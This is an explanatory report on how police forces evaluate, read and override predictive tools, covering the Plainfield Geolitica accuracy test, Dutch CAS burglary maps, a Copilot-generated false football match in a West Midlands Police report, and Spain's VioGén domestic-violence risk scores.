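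Some uses would be rejected before testing. Green gives predictive policing as an example of a use that neither greater accuracy nor better oversight can justify. A force that disagrees can still use the test. Suppose it takes 100 old map squares, plants errors such as duplicated burglaries in ten of them, and gives them all to its analysts under normal time pressure. If they catch eight of the ten and reject only five of the 90 sound squares, the force has some reason to rely on them. If they catch two, this small test has shown that the safeguard does not work. The test does not cover bias that runs through all the crime records, because such bias will not make any one square look odd.

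The evidence behind the critique comes largely from courts and laboratories, and not all of it supports the critique. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The research therefore gives more support for requiring proof that oversight works in a particular setting than for assuming that it always fails.

### What refusal leaves in place

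A police force that refuses a tool will still make errors, because it will send patrols based on a sergeant's hunch or an analyst's map, and probably nobody has tested those. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* describes a comparison in Los Angeles in which PredPol software predicted 4.7% of crimes and human analysts predicted 2.2%.

That is more than twice as many, but both missed at least 950. Andrew Ferguson, whom the paper quotes, suggests that both may be "terrible", in which case beating the analysts would not justify the expense. The percentages also mean little without the share of the city that the predictions covered. Catching 4.7% of crimes would be much better than chance if the predictions flagged 1% of the area, but not if they flagged 5%.

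The same problem affects comparisons of fairness. A study co-written by one of PredPol's founders found no significant difference in the racial proportions of arrests between patrols guided by PredPol and patrols guided by analysts. This result is reassuring only if the analysts' patrols were fair.

A better argument for software is that people can experiment on it. They can run the same case a thousand times with one fact changed, which they can't do with an officer. But the police benefit from this only if the supplier allows such tests. Green, too, thinks it unwise to rely on human judgement for every decision, and adds that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the old practice. A fair trial would therefore compare analysts working alone, analysts with a simple count of past crimes, and analysts with the proposed tool. If the simple count does as well as the tool, the force can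 use the count instead.

### How a simple model can give its reasons

One of the intelligence officers who wanted reasons for CAS's predictions said that even the top three reasons would be better than nothing. The data scientists thought the model was too complex for that, but reasons are fairly easy to extract from a logistic regression.

The total that such a model converts into a probability is a sum:

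*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is a variable's value in the square, each *b* is that variable's weight, or coefficient, and *b*₀ is the constant. Anyone who has the coefficients can therefore see what each variable adds to the total.

An operator usually wants to know why this square is riskier than others. The useful figure is therefore the coefficient multiplied by the difference between this square's value and the average square's value. Here is an invented model with five variables and a constant of −2.71:

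| Variable | Coefficient | This square | Average square | Coefficient × value | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries in the past two weeks | 0.60 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.20 | +1.14 |
| Weeks since the last burglary | −0.05 | 1 | 21 | −0.05 | +1.00 |
| Number of addresses | 0.004 | 150 | 50 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| Average house price (€100,000s) | 0.10 | 5 | 3 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Average age of residents | −0.02 | 50 | 40 | −1.00 | −0.20 |

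The average square has a total of −4.00, which gives a burglary probability of about 1.8%. In this square the products add up to 1.25, so the total is −1.46 and the probability is about 19%. The entries in the last column add up to the difference between the two totals, 2.54. An entry of +1.14 multiplies the odds of a burglary (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by *e*^1.14, or about 3.1.

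The top three reasons are that the square has had two burglaries in the past fortnight, the latest was a week ago, and it has three times the usual number of addresses. House prices contribute little, so a patrol probably makes more sense than a letter to wealthy residents about their locks. Ranking the plain products would have given a worse answer, because it would have put house prices third and left out how recent the last burglary was.

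The list becomes less reliable when variables are correlated, meaning they tend to rise and fall together. The two burglary variables largely record the same events, so the software has little basis for dividing the weight between them. Refitting the model on slightly different data might change their contributions from 1.14 and 1.00 to 1.80 and 0.34. The sum would still be 2.14 and the probability would stay the same, but the number of addresses would become the second reason on the list. A sensible display would combine the two variables into one entry for recent burglaries.

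Even a stable list of the model's top variables describes the calculation and does not establish what causes burglary. High house prices, for example, may stand in for something missing from the data. In a model with 47 variables, the top three might explain only a small part of the total, so the display should show how much they explain.

Subject to these cautions, an analyst who had the coefficients and the data could produce the list in a spreadsheet, so at least that part of CAS's opacity was an organisational choice.

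### Complex models and closed products

A model that combines hundreds of decision trees, for example, has no single coefficient for each variable. The effect of a recent burglary may depend on the season, the type of street and many other things. Developers can add software that estimates the reasons for a prediction by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes. The resulting list looks much like the one above, but it is an approximation, and two methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, so a persuasive list could do harm.

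The argument for a complex model is that it predicts better, and a force can ask the supplier to demonstrate this. The complex model and a simple one should be tested on the same later months, using data that neither developer has seen. Suppose that, with the same number of squares flagged, the simple model predicts 50 burglaries and the complex one 52. The force would be giving up exact reasons for each flag to predict two more burglaries. If the complex model predicts 80, the choice is much harder, and depends on whether officers need to know why a square was flagged to respond well.

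Secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. Robinson and Koepke found that suppliers routinely treated their methods as trade secrets and withheld them even from the police departments using their systems. Some of this secrecy may be unnecessary. Marciniak interviewed 18 police staff in analysis or planning and 12 employees of five predictive policing companies. One developer suggested that the company could publish its prediction algorithms without endangering its market position, because the main challenge was the "plumbing" in the background. One developer's opinion is weak evidence about the industry, but a police force could cite it when negotiating with a supplier for disclosure.

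The technical work behind a predictive tool is also a good reason to buy one. This work includes moving data between incompatible databases, running servers and fixing errors, and few police analysts are trained to do all of it. One analyst who built his own models told Marciniak that he could download new data only at two in the morning, while a neighbouring force with investment from Microsoft and IBM could do so every five minutes.

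A force that buys predictive software may also get decisions its supplier has made. One product manager told Marciniak that the company had to balance predictions officers agreed with against some that surprised them, so that officers would not complain of learning nothing new. Another company randomised which of the predicted areas it showed, partly to prevent over-policing. Either practice may be defensible, but an officer could be wrong to assume that the box on the screen marks the riskiest street. If nobody sets the priorities explicitly, they will follow whichever recorded crimes are most numerous and easiest to predict. Suppliers also keep updating software that runs on remote servers, so the version a force tests in March may not be the one its officers use in June.

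The contract with the supplier can address some of these problems. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* recommends that suppliers waive their intellectual property rights in certain contexts and accept regular independent audits. An auditor who only compares inputs with outputs may not need the source code, which weakens suppliers' objection that audits would expose trade secrets. The force should check carefully what any audit covers. HireVue, which sells recruitment software, commissioned an audit of one part of its technology and used the favourable result to suggest that the whole system was sound.

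### What a mixed group would accept

Managers and technical staff usually make these decisions without the people the tool will affect. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop that instead brought together 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics to discuss 13 uses of AI in British policing, with an explicit focus on racial bias.

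The participants worked in six mixed groups, which the organisers reshuffled for the afternoon. For each use, they received a sheet describing an example, its goals and its known risks. They rated the use green for low risk, amber if it should be deployed only in specific contexts with rigorous checks, or red for "do not deploy", and wrote down their reasons. Not every group reached or rated every use. The researchers analysed 76 worksheets.

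All three groups that rated hotspot mapping chose amber. They considered it legitimate to plan where police go, but objected to relying on arrest data and to treating more arrests as the goal. All four groups that rated individual risk assessment chose red, objecting to the idea itself. Participants suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend. Jorgensen and colleagues count three uses as rejected outright, which seems a little strong because the groups split between amber and red on two of them, predicting who will become a victim and advising whether to continue an investigation.

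The groups discussed much more than bias, repeatedly asking whether a tool works, whether it brings a real benefit and whether everyone would share in that benefit. They were more accepting of tools that gave officers additional information than of tools that might in effect decide for them. Like Green, they worried about proposals to keep a human in the loop that did not explain how this would work in practice.

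The ratings should not be generalised far beyond the workshop. The organisers recruited mainly through the networks of the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme on racial disparities, so people who refuse to work with the police on principle were absent. All the groups also considered the uses in the same order, which may have affected later ratings. Jorgensen and colleagues would consider it misuse for a force or supplier to cite the workshop as support for adopting a technology or as proof of consultation. A force would have to hold its own discussion about its own tool. Even then, a workshop with no power to block a purchase would fall short of the approval that Green wants.

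### Questions for a supplier

The force does not always have to reject a tool when the supplier gives a bad answer. It can write access to data, notice of updates and independent audits into the contract, and it can delay the launch until staff are trained. But better contract terms will not provide missing evidence that the tool works or that people can catch its mistakes. The supplier should answer in writing before the force pays for a pilot or gives up any analysts.

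| Question | Answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|
| Which decisions will the tool change, and how will we know if they improve? | It "supports officers", with no result that anyone could measure |
| What data does it use, and who recorded them? | The supplier will not list the data |
| What will an operator see about the reasons for each output? | Nothing, or explanations that nobody has checked against the model |
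| How does it compare with our analysts and with a simple count of past crimes? | The supplier has tested it only on the data used to build it |
| What evidence shows that staff like ours can catch its errors? | An assurance that a human makes the final decision |
| Do you rearrange or randomise outputs, and who sets the priorities? | This is confidential |
| Can we test each update before officers use it? | Updates arrive without notice |
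| Who may audit the tool, and may they publish the results? | Only an auditor the supplier chooses, or nobody |
| If we leave, can we take our data and analyses with us? | Only the raw data, or only with the supplier's consent |

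## Reading and checking a prediction

Once a force has a tool, its operators have to work out what each output means before they can judge whether it is right. Five questions cover most of this work, and it saves time to ask them in order:

1. What exactly does the output predict?
2. Over what period?
3. Compared with what?
4. Which records does it come from?
5. What has changed since those records entered the model?

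An analyst who starts with the records may read old burglary reports for an hour before noticing that the square is marked red for theft from cars.

### Four models in one police force

Outputs that look alike can predict very different things. West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, listed four machine-learning models that its own data laboratory had built, in reply to a freedom of information request about its work in 2025. One sorts one-square-kilometre squares by the relative likelihood of knife crime that injures young people over the next four weeks. Another does something similar for eight types of vehicle theft over the next month, in areas of 0.75 square kilometres. A "seasonality planner" forecasts whether each of 26 types of crime will get better or worse in each of the next 12 months, for a local policing area or the whole force. The fourth estimates the probability that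 someone who has stalked or harassed another person will go on to commit a high-harm crime, and a companion model does the same for victims.

A high category on the knife-crime map is therefore not a forecast of robberies at knifepoint or of injuries to people in their fifties, and it gives no information about tonight in particular. A square kilometre contains 64 squares of the size that CAS used, and four weeks contain 168 four-hour periods, so each prediction covers more than 10,000 of the combinations of square and period that a CAS operator worked with. Even if one stabbing were certain to happen somewhere in the square kilometre during the four weeks, the average chance for each combination would be less than 0.01%.

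The knife-crime and vehicle-theft predictions are relative. They compare places with one another, so some square will rank highest even in a quiet month. The stalking model gives a probability, which an operator can interpret without a comparison, but only if they know the period it covers. A 10% chance of serious violence within a month calls for a faster response than a 10% chance within ten years. The force did not give a period for this model in its reply.

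### Why a dark red square can mean a 0.4% chance

In an invented example, a block is one map square during one four-hour period, and the base rate of burglary is 1 in every 5,000 blocks. The model flags a block as having 20 times the average risk. If the model is exactly right, the chance of a burglary there is 20 × 1/5,000, which is 1/250 or 0.4%, and the police can expect one burglary for every 250 blocks flagged at that level.

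The flag may still be useful. A district with 1,000 squares has 42,000 blocks in a week and can expect about 8.4 burglaries. If the model flags 420 of those blocks, or 1%, they should contain about 1.7 burglaries, a fifth of the total. A manager who has to send patrols somewhere is better off choosing these blocks, but an officer who arrives at one of them has very little reason to expect a burglary there.

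Colours hide this, because each shade covers a range of probabilities. Suppose the map in the example colours blocks orange from 0.2% and dark red from 0.4%. A block at 0.39% is then orange and one at 0.40% is dark red, although the difference is only one burglary per 10,000 blocks. A block at 4% is also dark red, although its risk is ten times as high as that of the block at 0.40%. Most people associate dark red with danger, so few would guess that a dark red block can have a 99.6% chance of no burglary.

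Some maps set the threshold by rank, for example by colouring the top 1% of blocks dark red every week. If burglary halves everywhere, the risk in a typical dark red block falls from 0.4% to 0.2%, but the map looks the same. A force can avoid much of this confusion by printing "about 1 in 250, average 1 in 5,000" beside the colour.

Officers will not quickly correct a misreading through experience. Even if the model in the example is perfect, there is a 37% chance that none of 250 flagged blocks will have a burglary. Neither seeing nothing in 250 visits nor meeting a burglar on the third gives an officer much evidence about the model's accuracy.

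### 23,631 predictions in Plainfield

Low success rates are normal for rare crimes, so a tool's test results need careful interpretation. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a later reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate of less than 0.5%.

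The Markup's companion article, *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), describes the method. The journalists found the predictions on an unsecured cloud server and obtained crime reports and patrol records from the Plainfield police. The data covered 25 February to 18 December 2018. Geolitica produced 80 predictions a day. Each was for one type of crime or a fixed pair, in a box about 500 feet across, during a police shift of just over 11 hours. The journalists counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the predicted type happened in the box during the shift. They enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which favoured the software.

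Patrols could have distorted the test, because a patrol that deters a crime makes a good prediction look wrong. The journalists therefore removed the 129 predictions for which an officer had visited the box during the shift. There were so few because, according to Plainfield officials, the police never used the software to direct patrols and the visits were coincidences. As a result, patrols interfered with this test unusually little. Including the visited boxes made no significant difference to the results.

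| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Reported crimes that matched a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Success rate of predictions | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The Markup concluded that Geolitica's software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Given the base rate of each crime and Plainfield's area of about six square miles, boxes of the same size placed at random for the same length of time would have matched a robbery or aggravated assault about 0.05% of the time, and a burglary about 0.04%. By this rough estimate, Geolitica's predictions matched robberies and assaults about twelve times as often as chance, but burglaries only about twice as often. The Markup's conclusion therefore seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

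Chance is a low standard, however, because crime clusters. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Someone who knew those blocks could have done 11 times as well as chance. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also used the software, wrote that many officers there thought they could make similar predictions from their own experience. The Markup did not compare the software's predictions with those of such officers or with a simple count of past crimes in Plainfield. It has published its code and data, so others could test the simple count.

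The success rate also depends heavily on what counts as a success. When the journalists accepted a reported crime of any type as a match, the rate rose from under 0.5% to 18%. They also checked how many crimes the software had anticipated. Of the 336 reported crimes of the types it predicted, 34 (10%) matched a prediction. A supplier could quote 18% or 10% and a critic under 0.5%, all from the same predictions, but an officer who wants to know how often a flag is right needs the lowest figure.

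A single success is even weaker evidence. Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said that a restaurant robbery had happened ten feet from a predicted location. A captain in the same department told The Markup he was not familiar with the incident. The story is plausible, though, because a tool that makes 80 predictions a day will sometimes be right.

The test covered one small city in one year. Of the 38 police departments that The Markup approached, only Plainfield supplied enough patrol records. Geolitica had warned the Elgin police that its software might not work particularly well in places with little crime, so the software may have done better in a large city. The length of the shifts is a problem anywhere, though. Andrew Ferguson told The Markup that the point was to have officers in the right place at the right time, and officers learn little from an 11-hour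 window about when to be there.

### What the crime records miss

The Plainfield test included only crimes in police records. The Markup cites a 2019 US Bureau of Justice Statistics report that found only 41% of violent crime victims had reported the crime to the police. If unreported robberies and assaults in Plainfield followed the same pattern as reported ones, the real success rate would have been about 1.4% instead of 0.6%.

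Recorded crime may not follow the same pattern as actual crime. Reporting rates differ between groups, and a model trained on reported crime will tend to underestimate the risk where people rarely call the police. Testing the model against the same kind of records cannot reveal this error, because the unreported crimes are missing from both the training and test data. Patrols also make the comparison harder, since officers record some offences only because they were there to see them.

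The type of crime in the records can mislead too. The Plainfield police followed a rule of recording only the most serious offence in an incident. If a burglar killed the occupant of a house, the records would show a murder and no burglary. One of the most common categories, "offenses not covered by other classes", included kidnapping, drinking in public, illegal dumping and alerts from gunshot sensors. An operator who sees "other offences" rising in a square has to open the reports to find out which offences they are.

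Locations are less exact than they look on a map. Some Plainfield reports named only a road junction, and others gave a round house number that did not exist. Google's service for turning addresses into coordinates often returned points hundreds or thousands of feet from those of other services, so the journalists checked or placed hundreds of addresses by hand. An error of 500 feet, or about 150 metres, can move a burglary into a different 125-metre CAS square.

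This kind of error could explain why the CAS operators and the lead developer disagreed about whether cars could park where the tool predicted car burglaries. A victim might have given the nearest address instead of the car's location, or the software might have put the address in the wrong square. Both sides could also have been right, because a square of that size can contain both a pedestrian street and a car park. An email from the developer could not settle the question, but someone could have checked by reading the reports for the square to see where the victims had left their cars, and then going to look.

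### Three burglaries that nobody saw

Predicted times can be even less reliable than predicted places. Waardenburg describes how CAS operators wondered why the tool so often predicted burglaries in the morning and searched the police database for the times in burglary reports. When the residents had been out, a report usually gave a span, such as 08:00 to 18:00, because nobody knew when the burglar had come. The operators inferred that the model used the start of the span. They suggested another way to calculate the times, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method".

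Three invented burglary reports show how much the method of assigning a time to each crime matters. In two of them the residents were out from 08:00 to 18:00, and in the third they were out from 09:00 to 17:00. The tool divides the day into four-hour blocks. If it uses the time the residents left, all three burglaries go into the 08:00 to 12:00 block.

Another method, which crime analysts call aoristic analysis, spreads each burglary evenly over the hours when it could have happened. In a ten-hour span from 08:00 to 18:00, four hours fall between 08:00 and 12:00, four between 12:00 and 16:00, and two after 16:00, so the blocks receive 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 of a burglary. An eight-hour span from 09:00 to 17:00 adds 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125 to the same blocks.

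| Method | 08:00–12:00 | 12:00–16:00 | 16:00–20:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start time | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Even spread | 1.175 | 1.3 | 0.525 |
| Midpoint | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The peak moves from the morning to the afternoon although the reports are the same. With an even spread, the peak is very slight, and the difference between 1.3 and 1.175 is too small to plan patrols around. The midpoint of every span is 13:00, so the midpoint method produces an afternoon peak as sharp as the morning one, with no better evidence. All three burglaries could have happened at half past nine. The reports show only that the burglars came during the day, while people were out.

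An operator can test a morning peak by counting only the reports that place the burglary within an hour or so. If the peak remains, it is more likely to be real. The check can still mislead, because burglaries with known times are often ones where somebody was at home, a neighbour noticed or an alarm went off, and these may happen at different hours from the rest.

### What has changed since the last update

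CAS made its predictions a week in advance, from data updated weekly. By the last day on the map, the newest crimes in the data could be more than a week old, so the operator had to allow for anything that had changed since then, such as the arrest of a burglar.

The change has to be something the model's data doesn't already include. An arrest probably qualifies if the model has no data on arrests, but a week without burglaries doesn't, because CAS already counted recent burglaries. Other useful information might be that a landlord has replaced the locks in a block of flats or that a festival has ended.

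An operator also needs to know how much of the prediction depended on what changed. One of the Dutch intelligence officers told Waardenburg that when CAS predicted crime in a place for weeks, he checked whether the same suspect was always active there. He wanted to add a name and picture to the prediction, but the same search can lead an operator to take a place off the list. If one man is the suspect in four of the last five burglaries and is now in custody, most of the reason for marking the square red is gone. His arrest changes little if he is the suspect in only one of the five.

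### A football match that never took place

Written output needs a different kind of check from a map, because a sentence from a text generator may not be based on any record. Operators can at least assume that a red square on a map is based on crime records, even if some of those records are wrong.

In the autumn of 2025, West Midlands Police assessed the risk of disorder at Aston Villa's match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November. The force recommended that no away fans should attend, and on 16 October the city's safety advisory group agreed. After public criticism, the force wrote a report on its evidence for another meeting on 24 October. According to the report, Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

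*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) confirmed that there had been no such match. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, had interviewed people involved in planning for the fixture. One of them said the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.

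Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, had twice told Members of Parliament (MPs) that the error did not come from AI. He corrected this in January 2026, and the MPs accepted that he had not known AI was the source. In a letter to them, Guildford (2026) traced how the error had spread. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The results were emailed to the silver commander, who was responsible for the tactical plan and noted them in it. The intelligence manager repeated them at a meeting of senior officers on 17 September, and the match then appeared in the written report, dated 23 October.

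By then the claim had been circulating for 48 days. A colleague checking it could have found it in an email, a police plan and a briefing to senior officers, but these did not corroborate each other because all three relied on the same search. The only useful check was to open a source that did not depend on Copilot, such as the competition's results for 9 November 2023, which would have taken a few minutes. Copilot could have repeated the mistake if asked again.

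When a generated answer comes with a link, the operator has to open it and find the passage that supports the claim. Another error that Cooke found shows why, whether or not software produced it. The police report gave 5,000 as the number of officers deployed in the Netherlands when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that the 5,000 they had mentioned was how many they understood had policed an Israeli national team match in Paris. Someone who searched notes of the original conversation only for the number might have found it and approved the claim.

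The police report also described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into the river. Official Dutch reports recorded one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter whom members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown in. West Midlands Police had already assessed those reports, so the force had the correct version.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some key claims about the disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Evidence from the force suggested that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot. The committee concluded that the force failed to do "even basic due diligence". Part of the committee's evidence is confidential, so outsiders cannot always tell the software's errors from the officers' errors. The force had a procedure for validating intelligence, but Cooke found that some material in the report had not gone through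 it and that the commander responsible for intelligence had not helped to prepare the report.

The invented match did not cause the ban by itself. The advisory group made its original decision after oral briefings that did not mention the match, and both Cooke and the committee accepted that the real fixture was high-risk. But Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police conduct, said it was examining an allegation that a staff member had taken inaccurate information from AI searches and had not acted to keep it out of briefings. It had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

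Similar doubts about accuracy had led police in England and Wales to pause the use of AI in court statements by June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026).

A force that allows generated text in its briefings could require the operator to note beside each factual claim which record they opened to confirm it, and to delete any claim without one. Checking 20 claims at three minutes each would take an hour, which may be longer than writing the briefing from the records would have taken.

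## When officers follow a prediction and when they override it

An operator who has checked an output still has to decide whether to follow it. The operator can err by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one, and a police force that reduces one of these errors can easily increase the other. Officers will accept more of the software's mistakes if managers tell them to trust it, and they will also reject more of its correct outputs if managers praise them for questioning it.

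Automation bias leads people to accept wrong outputs, sometimes despite evidence in front of them that the output makes no sense. Selective adherence means following outputs that confirm what one already thinks and discounting those that do not. It can lead an officer to accept errors that look familiar and reject correct advice that looks strange.

In a hypothetical task, an officer must choose which of two escape routes to block. The prediction tool picks the right route in 80 of 100 cases and the officer working alone in 70, and their mistakes are unrelated.

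| Who is right | Cases | Officer who always follows the tool | Officer who follows it only when it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | Right | Right |
| Only the tool | 24 | Right | Wrong: rejects a right output |
| Only the officer | 14 | Wrong: accepts a wrong output | Right |
| Neither | 6 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total right | | 80 | 70 |

The officer with selective adherence gets 70 cases right, the same as without the tool, so the tool doesn't improve accuracy, though it may add some confidence. An officer who could always tell whether their own judgment or the tool's prediction was correct in the 38 disagreements would get 94 right. Overriding the tool is better than always following it only if the officer decides more than 24 of those 38 cases correctly.

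### An experiment with 124 Dutch officers

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested how Dutch police officers respond to advice that fits or contradicts their professional judgement. Contacts in four local departments sent an online survey to about 400 street-level officers in May 2021. Of the 152 who responded, 124 completed at least one of three scenarios, for a total of 294 responses to analyse.

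The scenarios described a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each one, the officer had to help seal off the area and saw a map with two possible locations. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of the locations. The officer then chose where to go.

The experiment had a two-by-two design: the advice either matched or contradicted what police officers had said in earlier interviews, and it came either with or without a one-sentence explanation. In the robbery scenario, for example, the interviewed officers had said that the offenders almost always escape by motorway in a fast car, so a location near the motorway matched their judgement and the other location did not. One explanation for the motorway location was that robbers often flee that way, and one for the alternative was that it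 would stop them from reaching the neighbouring town. Each officer saw a randomly chosen combination in each scenario.

The officers rated their trust in the advice on five questions, such as whether the AI had used the correct information, with a scale from 1 (no trust) to 7 (complete trust). The average ratings were as follows, with the number of responses in brackets:

| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
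|---|---|---|
| Contradicted professional judgement | 4.73 (72) | 4.98 (90) |
| Matched professional judgement | 5.26 (56) | 5.25 (76) |

The researchers used a statistical model that accounts for the same officer answering several times. Matching advice scored 0.38 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explained advice scored 0.13 points higher, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.40, so the data are compatible with explanations having no effect on trust. In the ratings, explanations seemed to help a little when the advice was unwelcome, but the test for this found no significant difference either.

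Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of following it by about 1.28 (log-odds coefficient 0.243, interval 0.006 to 0.480).

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "trust and follow" advice that matches their judgement. Their evidence for trust is direct, but their evidence for following combines two findings, that officers trusted matching advice more and that they were more likely to follow advice they trusted more. Together, these findings imply a small effect on following. The 0.38-point difference in trust raises the odds of following by about 10%, which would increase the share of officers who follow the advice from about 57% to 59%. The real difference in behaviour may be much larger, but the paper does not directly compare how often officers followed matching and contradictory advice.

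Officers' average rating of contradictory advice was also well above 4, the middle of the scale, so the ratings do not show that they distrusted it. However, the experiment may understate how much officers favour their own opinions, because it defined professional judgement using earlier interviews. An officer who privately thought that robbers avoid motorways would have been in the wrong group.

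Neither location was the right answer, so the experiment could not measure how often officers accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. The researchers also had a group of officers choose without advice, but left it out of the analysis because they could not use it to test their hypotheses. That group could have shown how many officers would have chosen the motorway without advice.

### Catching errors and correcting bias

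The Dutch result gives some reason to expect experienced officers to catch machine errors that look odd to them, but they are less likely to question a mistake that fits what they already believe. An officer who believes most local crime comes from one housing estate has little reason to question a model that keeps sending patrols there, even if it does so because earlier patrols recorded so many minor offences.

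Fair software may not correct unfair officers. If a developer adjusts a model so that it stops overestimating crime on an estate, its advice will differ from an officer's expectations most in the cases where the officer was biased. Selten and colleagues point out that officers may then reject the advice that would have made their decisions fairer. They recommend organisational safeguards, since a force cannot rely on individual officers to judge the quality of its software.

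### How Spanish police score domestic violence

Spain's VioGén system shows what officers do with a risk score in real cases. The Interior Ministry launched it in 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will suffer it again. It has been used for more than 7.1 million assessments covering over 831,500 women, according to *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025), which sets out the current rules. Spain had 111,166 active and supervised cases in September 2026 (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*).

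A police officer, never the woman, fills in the questionnaire. It covers matters such as money problems and controlling behaviour, and the officer marks each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "not known". Under the rules, officers should compare the woman's account with other sources, including the suspect, witnesses, relatives and documents, and leave as few answers as possible at "not known". The software then combines the answers and assigns a level of low, medium, high or extreme.

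The officer must complete the assessment before the woman leaves the police station, but can repeat it for up to 72 hours as more information arrives. Each risk level brings compulsory protection measures and a deadline for the next assessment. VioGén does not use machine learning, and its thresholds do not change as police use it. It is opaque to outsiders mainly because of secrecy.

The rules say that the officer makes the final decision and may agree or disagree with the system. In practice, the officer may raise the level at the end of the assessment because of signs that the questionnaire does not cover, but may not lower it. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' official manual, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), describes the estimate as an aid to the professional's decision and adds that it does not prove that the reported events happened.

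### How often officers kept the score

Officers using VioGén kept its automatic score in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to the system's code or data and took the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a syndicated New York Times report, attributes a similar figure to Spanish officials. This makes the figure plausible, but it describes practice before the 2025 rules.

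If a 5% override rate had applied to all 7.1 million assessments, officers would have raised the level about 356,000 times. The rate alone does not show whether they were right to leave the other 95% unchanged.

Officers sometimes accepted a risk score that was wrong. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) reports that VioGén classed Lobna Hemid as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the result, and she went home with no further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody and left the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death.

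Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women who had been assessed by VioGén, according to government figures in The Star. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had a score of negligible or low. This is alarming, but the scores could still have been informative. If, for example, 90% of all the women assessed were in those two lowest levels, the other 10% would account for 43 of the 98 deaths, and a woman in that smaller group would have faced about seven times the risk of a woman in the lowest two levels.

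In the ministry's figures on repeated violence, about 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score reported further harm. An officer who raised every negligible score would have anticipated further reported harm in about one case in twelve and used scarce protection on the other eleven women, who reported none. To find out how many of the deaths an override might have prevented, reviewers would need to know what information the officers had at the time beyond the questionnaire.

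Independent evidence on VioGén is limited. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the published research has been relatively positive, but that critics object to evaluations by people who work on the tool with the government. In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas' summary of its independent audit, 80% of the women interviewed reported problems with the system and only 35% knew their score, but Eticas acknowledges that its sample does not represent all victims.

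### The 2025 version

VioGén-2, the new technical platform, began operating in October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The police rules that accompany it took effect on 30 June 2025 and removed the lowest risk level, *no apreciado*, or "not detected", partly because some women at that level later suffered serious attacks. The lowest level is now "low", which the Interior Ministry describes, much less reassuringly, as the average risk among women who are already victims.

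The new label could make officers and judges more careful, but the review schedule changed less than the label did. Under the old rules, police reviewed *no apreciado* cases every three months, according to the Ministerio de Igualdad. They now have up to 90 days to review a low-risk case, or 60 if court measures are in force.

Other changes give people more information. Officers must tell the woman her risk level and the most important indicators in her case. The software also flags potentially lethal cases to the courts and recommends a further assessment there, which could catch a mistake if someone has time to do it. Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that Spain's lead prosecutor on violence against women considers VioGén-2 a "good" tool, but that victim assessment units are overloaded or do not exist yet.

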